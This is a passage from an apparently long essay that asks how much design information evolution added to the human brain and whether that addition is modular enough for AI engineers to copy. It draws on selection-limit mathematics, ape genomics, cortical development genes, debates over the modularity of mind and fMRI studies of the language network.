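Yudkowsky also used the limit to estimate how much meaningful information the whole human genome could hold. According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, computer simulations did not support his mathematics. The physicist David MacKay had argued in 1999 that evolution can exceed the limit when organisms reproduce sexually.

Each animal in MacKay's model has G yes-or-no positions in its genome, and its fitness is the number of positions in the good state. This fitness is *additive*, meaning that each position contributes the same amount regardless of the others. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half breeds. If the positions start at random, the number of good ones varies between animals with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Children receive a mixture of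 their parents' genes, which renews the variation and allows a similar gain in the next generation. Without this mixing, the population gains only about one bit per generation.

If the genome has G = 10<sup>8</sup> relevant bits, √G is 10,000, and the first round of selection adds about 4,000 good bits. At that rate, selection could set nearly every position in tens of thousands of generations. The human line had 260,000 generations, so its short history would no longer limit how much new design could evolve.

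The limit based on counting survivors doesn't apply to MacKay's population because no animal has to start with the whole right combination. Thousands of good variants become slightly more common at the same time, and sex brings them together in later generations. One death can also remove many bad variants at once.

Worden answers that additive fitness is absurdly unrealistic. A protein's shape depends on its whole sequence, so evolution can't improve it by adding good letters one by one in any order. A chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing. In a brain, cells of type A may have to connect to type B but not to C or D. Fitness in such cases is more like a product than a sum, so if any factor is zero, fitness is zero.

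Worden also gives an example of how slow evolution would then be. A new sense organ needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2 per cent. About one animal in 16 has the right version of a stage by chance, and that version takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can think of no way for sex to speed this up.

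But sexual reproduction would speed up this evolution if each stage were useful by itself, because all ten stages could then spread during the same 130 generations and combine in the same animals. Evolution would need the full 1,300 generations only if each stage were useless until the one before it had spread. So resolving the disagreement requires knowing how much improvements to a brain depend on one another.

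### Which limit applies

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information by comparing what evolution produces with selection and without it:

D = Σ ψ log<sub>2</sub>(ψ/φ),

where ψ is the probability of each outcome under selection and φ is its probability under chance alone. If selection always produces one particular DNA letter, where chance would make all four equally likely, D is 2 bits. For a sexual population of N animals, they found that

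gain per generation ≤ 2N × C,

where C measures how much fitness varies. When one offspring in 2<sup>k</sup> breeds and the rest do not, C equals k, which was the whole of Worden's allowance. The general bound is looser by a factor of 2N, or 20,000 for a population of 10,000.

A population can approach the looser bound only if selection on each position in the genome is weak. Variants then become more or less common largely by chance, with the better ones slightly favoured, and each bit of information gained requires far fewer deaths than when strong selection spreads a variant quickly. In a simulation with 1,000 positions, selection kept the better variant at each position about 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This amounts to only 0.088 bits per position, but 88 bits in total about the trait the positions jointly control.

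Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 animals with modest variation in fitness could in theory gain 600 bits of information per generation. They doubt that our ancestors gained this much, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Most that 260,000 generations could add |
|---|---|---|
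| Worden's illustrative share for the nervous system | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 32 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' illustration, whole genome | 600 | 20 megabytes |
| MacKay's model with 10<sup>8</sup> relevant bits | thousands | 12 megabytes, the whole of the assumed genome |

How much information natural selection can create depends heavily on how strongly genes interact. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this with a standard model of evolution, in which a random genome of five million letters improves one mutation at a time. If the letters do not interact, about three-quarters of them change before the genome reaches the best possible sequence. If every letter affects the value of every other, evolution stops after about 17 improvements, because any further single change would reduce fitness.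 The rest of the genome is still random, even though selection now opposes a change to any letter of it. Counting the letters that selection protects, which gives at least 49 megabytes for humans, can therefore greatly overstate how much information selection created.

MacKay was right that one bit per generation is not a general law for sexual species, but his model leaves out the interactions that a complicated organ depends on, as Worden pointed out. Brain evolution probably falls between their two models. Many traits, such as height, depend on thousands of variants whose small effects roughly add up, and selection could have enlarged the brain by acting on such variants much faster than Worden allows. New circuits whose parts work only together would have evolved more slowly. Thirty-two kilobytes is therefore a reasonable guess for the design of such circuits, but evolution could have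 added more in total.

### Differences in the DNA

The common figure of 99 per cent identity between human and chimpanzee DNA is based only on single-letter differences in stretches that line up. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) read the genomes of six ape species almost from end to end, including repetitive regions that earlier efforts skipped. When they compared the species, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match. Each ape had gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 protein-coding genes relative to humans. The researchers date the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which would lower the 32 kilobytes only a little.

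Tens of millions of mutations separate humans from chimpanzees, more than David Deutsch implied when he inferred from the small number of differences that AI researchers might need just one more idea. If 20 million single-letter changes arose on the human line, a list of them and their positions would fill about 25 megabytes. But most mutations have no noticeable effect, and biologists have to work out which ones matter.

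One approach is to look for DNA that changed unusually fast. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,596 such regions, covering 1.7 million letters, or 0.05 per cent of the genome. Some of them switch genes on in developing brain and heart cells, and there are signs that selection favoured changes in them. But these regions also mutate unusually often, and chimpanzees have 2,517 of them by the same test, so rapid change in DNA is not enough to produce a human mind.

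*Human accelerated regions* are a more selective list. These DNA sequences stayed almost the same across mammals, which suggests that they do something important, and then changed quickly in humans. There are about 3,000, averaging 260 letters each, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. About 96 per cent lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and many control when and where genes are active. In mice, the human version of one region, HARE5, made the cells that produce neurons divide more and enlarged the cortex.

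In 2025 a team led by Yin Shen at the University of California, San Francisco, put human accelerated regions into chimpanzee neurons in a dish. The cells normally grew only one or two of the projections that carry signals between neurons, but they grew more with the human DNA. These regions make up only a small part of the 1 per cent difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. All 3,000 together contain about 800,000 letters, whereas 1 per cent of the genome is 30 million. Gadye's account of the work for the university, *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, is therefore wrong to call them a big portion of that difference.

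### A human gene in chimpanzee tissue

Humans also have some genes that no other living animal has. One such gene, *ARHGAP11B*, arose on the human line as a partial copy of an older gene, *ARHGAP11A*. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* studied what the gene does using *organoids*, small balls of tissue that grow from stem cells and imitate early brain development. The study counted basal progenitors, dividing cells that produce many of the neurons in the cortex and are more numerous in human organoids than in chimpanzee ones.

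When researchers made chimpanzee organoids express *ARHGAP11B*, the number of basal progenitors doubled. When they blocked the gene's function in human organoids, the number fell to the chimpanzee level. They then had to rule out the older gene, *ARHGAP11A*, as the cause, since the two are so similar. They removed both genes from human organoids and restored one or the other. Lack of *ARHGAP11B* reduced an important type of basal progenitor, but lack of *ARHGAP11A* did not.

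This is strong evidence that one gene controls one step in building a larger cortex. The review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes experiments in which other researchers put the gene into whole animals. Marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger cortex, which folded at an age when it is normally smooth. In 2016 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues traced the gene's effect on progenitor cells to a single changed DNA letter, which alters the end of the protein.

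None of these experiments measured intelligence, and the gene may have been only one of many contributors. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* notes that the chimpanzee cortex already has several times as many neurons as the macaque cortex. Human-specific genes cannot explain that difference, so primates had other ways to enlarge the cortex long before the human line began. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* adds that much of what distinguishes human biology may come from using shared genes differently, through many changes with small effects. If so, the additive models are a better guide to how the cortex grew than to how its circuits changed.

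### Genes as rules for growing a brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can be one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 750 megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Specifying which neuron a connection goes to takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or more than 450 terabytes. This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome could hold even if it encoded nothing else.

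Anthony Zador, in his 2019 critique of pure learning, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. It does not apply to every animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full list of their roughly 7,000 connections would take only about 7 kilobytes. Its genome could hold that many times over. But large brains have to grow from rules. A rule that connects cells of one type to nearby cells of another type is as short for a billion cells as for a hundred.

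Zador argues that the rules themselves produce much of an animal's behaviour without learning, because an animal that had to learn everything would die before it finished. Burrowing shows how specific inherited behaviour can be. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, and deer mice dig short ones without, even when they have grown up in a laboratory and never seen a burrow. In 2013 Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed the two species and found that a few regions of the genome accounted for much of the difference.

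In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether so little genetic information can encode useful abilities. They gave each unit in an artificial neural network a short binary label. A second, much smaller network, which stood in for the genome, learned to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two units it joined. This compressed several standard networks by factors of hundreds or more. When the small network was used to generate the large one again, the new network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one before any training of its own. The compressed rules also helped networks learn new tasks on harder problems, but not on simple ones.

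This makes a small human addition to brain design more plausible, because a short change to a growth rule can alter billions of connections. In the same way, a few hundred lines of code can define and train a language model whose learned connections fill many gigabytes. But Shuvaev and colleagues found their short rules by repeatedly training the large network on the task and fitting the small one to the result, rather than by trying out short rules directly. Their experiment shows that a compact description can exist, and that finding it may take much more work than storing it.

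### From a short description to a short search

A small addition can be hard to find, though the fifth premise implies otherwise. A 32-kilobyte change is one of 2<sup>260,000</sup> possible changes of the same length, a number with more than 78,000 digits. No computer could try them all, so the search has to keep partial successes and build on them.

Suppose the 260,000 yes-or-no choices come in groups, and that a design improves only when a whole group is right. If each group has b choices and the searcher works on one group at a time, the search takes at most

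(260,000/b) × 2<sup>b</sup>

trials.

| Choices that must be right together | Most trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 520,000 |
| 10 | 27 million |
| 20 | 14 billion |
| 40 | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| All 260,000 | more than 10<sup>78,000</sup> |

Every row describes a change of the same length. A laptop could finish the first search if each trial were quick, but no computer could finish the last. The calculation understates the difficulty, because it assumes the searcher knows which choices belong together and can recognise each improvement. In Peck and Waxman's model with strong interactions, the search soon reaches a point where no single change helps.

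The human line must have evolved in fairly small steps. If 10,000 animals bred in each generation, about 2.6 billion, or 2<sup>31</sup>, bred over 260,000 generations. Chance alone could thus supply about 31 bits of new design in one step, but hardly 60. Worden uses similar reasoning to dismiss Berwick and Chomsky's theory that one mutation produced Merge, the rule for combining words, but his calculation does not rule it out. He supposes that Merge needed 24 bits of new design and puts the chance of this arising in a population of about 2<sup>13</sup> people at 2<sup>−11</sup>, or one in 2,000. However, 200,000 years contain 8,000 generations, and if each brings new combinations, the change should arise about four times, though it might still die out while rare.

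The small steps in human evolution are encouraging for engineers, but finding them may have taken luck, and we would not be here to discuss them if our lineage had not found them. Engineers also have an advantage over selection, so the limit on how fast evolution can work does not apply to them. An animal's death provides little information about what was wrong with it, whereas the usual way of training a neural network calculates from each error how to adjust every connection.

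But evolution tested each step in an ape that already worked, and the change is short only as an edit to an ape genome. Specifying the one-letter change in *ARHGAP11B* among three billion letters takes about 33 bits, and the change helps to produce a larger cortex because the surrounding cells can already build a cortex. In information theory, the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. A translator from DNA to computer code would have to cover how cells divide, move and connect, which could take far more than 32 kilobytes. Some human changes may have short equivalents in a machine, as extra neurons correspond to a larger network, but a gene that redirects one type of connection has no equivalent in a machine that lacks that type of connection.

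## What it means to call the mind modular

The argument's third premise is that late human additions are separable from the older brain around them. Otherwise, an engineer could not copy one on its own. Whether modularity supports this premise depends on what "modular" means, and researchers use the word for three properties. A system may be closed to most of the information in the rest of the mind, it may serve one kind of task, or it may be able to change without disturbing everything else. The premise requires the last property, and a system can have either of the others without it.

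### Fodor's closed systems

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "modular" its strictest sense in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He listed nine features and counted a system as a module if it had most of them to a considerable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine features.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences |
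| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input appears, whatever the person wants |
| Limited central access | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps |
| Speed | It takes about half a second or less |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind |
| Shallow outputs | It gives simple results such as "dog", not theoretical ones such as "proton" |
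| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuits in the brain |
| Characteristic breakdown | Injury can impair it in a distinctive way |
| Characteristic development | It appears in much the same order and at much the same age in all children |

Fodor considered encapsulation more or less essential to modularity. His standard evidence was visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. Someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer, so the knowledge that they are equal does not reach the system that produces the experience. Fodor thought this was useful because an animal that saw what it expected instead of what was there would not survive for long.

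Speech perception seems less closed. In 1970 Richard and Roslyn Warren played sentences in which a noise covered the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange.

The evidence on vision is harder to interpret. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one. But the difference disappeared in a later study in which participants were told to report only how far away the target looked. The effort of throwing may therefore have changed people's judgements of distance without changing how far away the target looked to them.

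### Specialised parts and separately changeable parts

*Functional specialisation* is a weaker property. A specialised system serves one kind of task much more than others, however much information it uses. A spam filter, for example, has one job even if it can read the user's address book, calendar and old emails. Such a filter is specialised but not encapsulated. It is also separately changeable, because a programmer can replace it without changing the rest of the computer.

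Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, explained in 1962 why evolution might favour systems with separately changeable parts. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. One assembles a whole watch in a single run, and if a customer interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

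If an interruption comes with probability p at each piece, a watchmaker has to place on average

((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / p

pieces to finish a unit of n. With p = 0.01, the first watchmaker places about 2.3 million pieces for every finished watch. The second has 111 units to build and places about 1,200.

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the pieces within each part affect one another strongly but the parts affect one another only weakly. For example, heat in a building spreads quickly through a room but slowly through the walls. Biologists similarly call traits *quasi-independent* if selection can alter one with little effect on the others. *Evo Devo meets the mind* distinguishes modules in an organism's development from the mental modules that psychologists describe.

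Near decomposability also makes a design much easier to search for, because when parts are weakly linked, only small groups of choices have to be right together.

A specialised part may still be hard for evolution to change without changing other parts. Lungs have a specialised job, but evolution could not easily change their number, because the process that produces two lungs also produces the symmetry of the rest of the body. Similarly, some evidence on brain growth suggests that evolution cannot freely enlarge one area of the brain while leaving the others the same size.

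### Illusions, faces and reading

Roger Shepard drew an illusion in which a large monster seems to chase a small one down a corridor, although the two figures are the same size on the page. Knowing this does not change what people see. The visual system works out size partly from distance, and the drawing places one monster farther down the corridor. So although perceived size is unaffected by the viewer's knowledge, it cannot be changed separately from perceived distance, and a mutation that altered the perception of distance would alter the perception of size too.

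Face recognition is specialised. Some people with brain injuries can no longer recognise faces but can still see and name objects. Genes also seem able to affect this ability without affecting much else. In 2010 Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues reported that scores on a test of memory for faces correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. The scores had little relation to memory for words or abstract art. Face recognition may be less encapsulated, since people often fail to place a familiar face in an unexpected setting.

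Reading is specialised too, but it uses visual cortex that is far older than writing, so a mutation in the genes that build this cortex would probably also affect how people see faces and objects. Natural selection could hardly change reading alone, but a teacher can teach a child a second alphabet without changing how the child talks. Whether a part can be changed separately therefore depends on what is changing it. An engineer may be able to separate parts that evolution could not, and the reverse may also be true.

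### Why Fodor excluded thought

Fodor applied his theory to perception and language, not to reasoning or planning. He argued that deciding what to believe has two features that no encapsulated system could have. First, it is *isotropic*, meaning that any fact might bear on any question. Even botany can inform astronomy. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a jump in radioactive carbon in Japanese cedar rings from the year 775, which researchers now attribute to a violent solar storm. Second, it is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs, for example on how simple the belief makes that system.

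Fodor concluded that scientists could explain perception but had little hope of explaining thought, because science succeeds only where nature has "joints to carve it at". If he was right, the most distinctively human abilities, such as science and long-range planning, belong to the part of the mind that is hardest to divide, which would weaken the third premise. But a system can use information from everywhere and still be easy to replace, as the spam filter shows. Fodor's argument rules out encapsulated thought, but the mechanisms that produce thought could still have parts that can be changed separately.

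### The case for massive modularity

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, rejected the line that Fodor drew. They compared the mind to "hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", as Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, quotes them. Cosmides and Tooby, in *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, take up William James's suggestion from 1890 that people are more intelligent than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer. Their case rests on three claims:

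- Different adaptive problems need different solutions.
- A general-purpose mechanism would have too many possibilities to consider.
- Specialised mechanisms outcompete general ones.

An *adaptive problem* is one that came up repeatedly in a species' past and affected how many offspring its members had. Choosing food and choosing a mate are both adaptive problems, but the standards that work for one would work badly for the other. Cosmides and Tooby argue that each problem therefore needs its own "crib sheet" of built-in assumptions. Assuming that something has beliefs and desires helps to predict what a person will do, but not where a falling rock will land.

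A weakness of this claim is that it is unclear how to count problems. Villena notes that choosing a mate divides into smaller problems, and these into smaller ones still, with no obvious place to stop. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, give the example of a crab's shell. Some predators cut shells with pincers and others crush them. The shell is a general defence if cutting and crushing are separate problems, and a specialised one if both are the single problem of attack. Evolution can also put an old mechanism to a new use. An animal that can recognise its relatives to avoid mating with them might use the same mechanism to decide whom to help.

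The claim about possibilities concerns *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of options multiplies with every step. Suppose a hunter could do any of 20 things at each moment and plans ten moments ahead. There are 20<sup>10</sup>, or about ten trillion, possible plans. A mechanism built for stalking that considered only three actions at each moment would leave 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, plans.

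But this reduction comes from knowing which three actions matter, and a general planner with the same knowledge would also have 59,049 plans to consider. Wheeler and Atkinson therefore separate the mechanism from the information it uses. Their example is Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. Shakey had detailed information about its rooms and blocks but used a general planning program. It worked, though very slowly.

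The philosopher Richard Samuels adds that a system can have access to everything in memory without examining all of it, just as a reader with a catalogue need not open every book in a library. This answers the claim that only encapsulated systems could finish in time, but it doesn't explain how a mind finds the relevant facts, which AI researchers call the *frame problem*. A rule for picking out relevant facts isn't enough by itself, because something must first pick out the relevant rule.

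To show that specialists beat generalists, Wheeler and Atkinson compare Shakey with Rodney Brooks's robots, which coped with busy rooms in real time using separate layers of control for each behaviour. This is modest evidence from simple tasks. Language models have since greatly strengthened the case for general learners, because they learn many kinds of task by one procedure. Villena also objects that natural selection only favours the better of the variants that exist, not the best design an engineer could imagine. Those variants were never limited to a mind made of specialists or a single all-purpose reasoner. In the crab example, a perfect defence against pincers is worth little to an animal that another predator crushes five minutes later.

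In an argument close to Simon's, the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that a complex system can evolve only if its parts can change separately, so the human mind must consist of such parts. This would directly support the third premise, but the lungs show that evolution can build complex bodies without making every trait separately changeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs another argument from his work, which is that animal minds are massively modular and human minds extend them in small steps, so human minds are massively modular too. But even if each step preserved most of the separation between parts, a long series of steps could remove it.

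### Connecting the specialists

Fodor also objected in 2000 that a mind made entirely of specialised mechanisms would need something to send each piece of information to the right mechanism. A mechanism that did this for every kind of information would itself be general.

The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered by comparing specialised mental systems to enzymes. Thousands of enzymes in a cell float among the same molecules, and each acts only on those that fit it. Specialised systems could likewise share one pool of information, without a separate system to direct inputs to them. This works well if the right inputs are easy to detect. But deciding whether a conversation is a trade, a threat or a joke may take a lot of thought, and Cosmides and Tooby themselves say that people use rules for detecting cheats only after they have understood a situation as an exchange.

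Specialised systems also have to combine their results, and one proposal is that language does this for humans. In the 1990s Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall while toddlers watched, then turned the children around until they lost their bearings. The children searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often. They were using the shape of the room but not the colour of the wall. Adults used both, but made the toddlers' mistake while repeating a stream of speech.

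Perhaps talking had occupied the system that combines shape with colour. But in 2001 Amy Learmonth and colleagues found that toddlers did use a coloured wall in a larger room, so language cannot be the only way to combine the two. If language does connect older systems, it could be a small, separable addition and still be of little use to a machine that has no such systems to connect. That would be a problem for the fourth premise, that machines already have the older base or can do without it.

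Results from intelligence tests raise a different doubt. People who do well at one kind of reasoning tend to do well at others, as we would expect if a general mechanism contributed to all of them. Specialised mechanisms that share components could produce the same pattern, but this would still be a problem for the third premise, because changing a shared component would affect every ability that uses it.

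### The Wason selection task

The best-known evidence for massive modularity comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In one version, each of four cards has a person's destination on one side and their means of transport on the other. The visible sides read "Boston", "Arlington", "subway" and "cab". The participant has to turn over only the cards that could show someone breaking the rule "If a person goes into Boston, then that person takes the subway."

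The answer is "Boston" and "cab". The Boston traveller may not have taken the subway, and the cab passenger may have gone to Boston. The subway card is irrelevant because the rule allows people to take the subway anywhere. According to Cosmides and Tooby, fewer than 25 per cent of people usually get this kind of problem right, even when the topic is familiar.

People do much better if breaking the rule means cheating. For example, the rule might be "If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his chest", where eating cassava is a privilege that men earn by getting the tattoo. Between 65 and 80 per cent of people correctly check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides and Tooby report similar results from several countries, including among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They infer that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting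 those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it.

A reversed version of the task tests whether looking for cheats simply helps people think logically. Take the offer "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10." The person who made the offer can catch a cheat by checking the cards for someone who took the $10 and someone who kept the watch. The logically correct choice is the other two cards, for someone who gave up the watch and someone who did not get the $10. Most people choose the cards that would catch a cheat, so they cannot simply be applying the ordinary logic of "if".

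In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed an explanation that does not need a mechanism for detecting cheaters. They argued that people hardly reason about the cards and choose the ones that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. An ordinary rule brings to mind the cases that fit it, such as people going to Boston by subway. If the story makes people think of the cases that *break* the rule, they will check the right cards, whatever the topic.

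To test this, Sperber and colleagues wrote stories with no cheating in them. In one, a faulty machine has been printing an A instead of an E on the back of some cards with a 6 on the front. A man repairs it and says that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. The story draws attention to cards with a 6 and an A, and more than half the participants correctly chose to check the 6 and the A, though people usually find the task very hard when the rule concerns only numbers and letters. Stories about cheats may also draw attention to the combination that breaks the rule, because the idea of a cheat already combines taking a benefit with not meeting the conditions for it.

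Fodor argued in 2000 that the two kinds of rule also differ in logic. "If you eat cassava, you must have a tattoo" imposes a duty on people, whereas the Boston rule describes what they do. Villena makes the related point that people might have a mechanism for detecting any broken obligation, including cheating.

Cosmides and Tooby reply that people do worse when a violation would be an innocent mistake. In 2002, they and Valerie Stone described R.M., a man with brain damage who solved 70 per cent of problems about safety rules, such as wearing gloves to handle something dangerous, but only 39 per cent of problems about social exchange. Both kinds of rule impose a requirement, so neither general relevance nor a general mechanism for obligations easily explains the gap. However, R.M.'s damage was extensive, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such patients have other social difficulties.

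The experiments show clearly that how well people reason depends on what they are reasoning about. They do not settle whether people evolved a mechanism specifically for detecting cheats. Even if they did, one specialised mechanism would be weak evidence that the mind has thousands, and people may be unable to lose or gain that mechanism without changes to the rest of their social understanding.

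### Redefining or dropping the word

In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban defended modular theories by dropping most of Fodor's features and keeping functional specialisation. On this definition, a module for reasoning need not be fast, automatic or closed to other information. But as Villena points out, nearly every mental mechanism is specialised to some extent, so the claim that the mind consists of modules becomes almost impossible to deny.

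*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) proposes giving up the word "modularity" and argues that Fodor and evolutionary psychologists have been describing the mind at different levels of analysis. Fodor described it as people ordinarily do, with a self that has beliefs and makes decisions, and his modules are the systems that this self can't access or control. Evolutionary psychologists describe only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and treat the self as the product of many such mechanisms. At this level, every mechanism uses some inputs and not others, so calling some of them "encapsulated" doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

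In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) replies that the disagreement is real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he argues that most supporters of massive modularity also think that modules deal with particular subjects, while their opponents deny that reasoning is specialized in this way. How much of the mind consists of such mechanisms remains a factual question.

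Pietraszewski and Wertz also warn against asking how many mechanisms the mind has. The digestive system is one mechanism, but so are the small intestine within it and each of the tiny projections that line the intestine. The mind can likewise be divided at different levels, so a claim such as "thousands of modules" is hard to use in an argument about AI. An engineer would learn more from knowing how much design information the parts contain and how strongly they are linked.

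### The iron law of intelligence

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, applied massive modularity to AI. His law is that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing "makes you stupid about ...". He concluded that there is no master algorithm for intelligence, and that adding more neurons or transistors would not produce it. He argued that intelligence grows by collecting different programs, which he called idiot savants. Designers would also have to give these programs common formats and decide which should take control when they conflict. Tooby experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety.

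The iron law resembles a mathematical result from the 1990s. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. But people and machines meet only a small, orderly selection of those problems. Objects last, causes come before effects, and similar things tend to behave alike. A learner that exploits such regularities can do well at many tasks without a separate program for each.

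Larger language models trained on more data have become better at translation, programming and mathematics together, which counts against Tooby's prediction about scale. Specialisation may still be necessary, though, since training may itself produce specialised parts inside a network.

Massive modularity partly supports the original argument and partly weakens it. If the parts can be changed separately, a designer can add and test them one at a time, as Simon's second watchmaker would. But there may be a great many parts to add, in which case Deutsch would be wrong to hope that only a single idea is missing.

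The limit on how fast evolution can add information suggests that most of these parts are not recent. At one bit per generation, the human line could have gained 260,000 bits. Divided among a thousand new mechanisms, that is 260 bits each, or about 32 characters of plain text. Evolution may have worked faster, and new mechanisms may reuse old designs with small changes. If neither is true, most of the specialised programs must have existed before the human line began. The human addition could then be short, as the second premise requires, because most of Tooby's long list would belong to the older base. Engineers would not have to write that list if a general learner could produce the programs from data.

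## How specialised the human brain is, and how it becomes so

Different parts of an adult's brain do different jobs, and one of the clearest divisions is between language and the rest of thought. How far this supports the third premise, that what evolution added to the human brain is separable from what came before, depends on how the parts form. Genes could lay out each part, or a fairly uniform brain could divide up the work as it learns. If learning creates the parts, a map of the adult brain shows little about what evolution added.

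### Four networks

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the oxygen-rich blood that flows to active parts of the brain. The scanner records this signal in *voxels*, blocks a few millimetres wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. A *network* is a group of areas, often far apart, that become active together.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes the networks for language, for reasoning about other minds and for many kinds of difficult tasks. Other researchers have found a network for reasoning about physical events.

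| Network | Main location | Responds strongly to | Responds little to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Left frontal and temporal lobes | Understanding and producing speech, writing and sign | Arithmetic, computer code, other people's beliefs |
| Theory of mind | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and along the midline | Working out what people think or want | Difficult puzzles |
| Physical reasoning | Frontal and parietal lobes | Predicting how objects will fall or collide | Sentences |
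| Multiple demand | Frontal and parietal lobes | Working memory, arithmetic, computer code, new problems | Passive reading or listening |

*Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 40 people watched short films of unstable towers of yellow and blue blocks on a floor that was half red and half green. Sometimes people had to judge which half of the floor more blocks would land on, and sometimes whether the tower had more yellow or blue blocks. Because the films were the same and the two judgements were about equally hard, areas that were more active when people predicted the fall were probably doing something specific to physical reasoning. Several of these areas also responded when people had to remember locations in a grid, a standard test for the multiple-demand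 network, although the finer patterns of activity differed. The physical-reasoning network did not overlap with the language network.

### Finding a network in one person

Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, scanned 52 people as they read twelve-word sentences and lists of made-up words such as "gowled" and "chovying". Each person read them while doing several tasks, such as pressing a button after each sentence or answering a question about it. In each of five broad regions of the left hemisphere where language areas usually lie, the team selected the 10% of voxels that most clearly responded more to sentences than to made-up words.

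The team compared the selections using the Dice coefficient,

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of voxels in two selections and |A ∩ B| is the number in both. D is 1 if the selections are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Within one person, it averaged 0.59 when the task was the same and 0.50 when the tasks differed. Between two people doing the same task, it was only 0.13. Two random selections of a tenth of the same region would average 0.10, so within these broad regions, one person's language areas are a poor guide to another's. Older studies that averaged many brains could therefore make neighbouring networks look like one.

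The language areas responded several times as strongly to sentences as to made-up words, whatever the task. The multiple-demand network responded to both sentences and made-up words whenever the task required more than pressing a button.

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call this way of locating the language network circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it is selective for language. They also doubt that the network could understand a text if the network were cut out of the brain and kept in a vat.

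The charge of circularity is only partly right. Gao and colleagues used one scan to select the voxels and another to measure them, and the selection doesn't guarantee that language areas will show little activity during arithmetic. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* (2020) also reports finding a matching network without a language task, by identifying areas whose activity rises and falls together. But the selection method assumes that language means sentences, and it leaves out the gestures and social setting of real conversation. The critics are probably also right about the vat, because a part can have its own job and still be useless without the rest of the brain.

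### Reasoning without language

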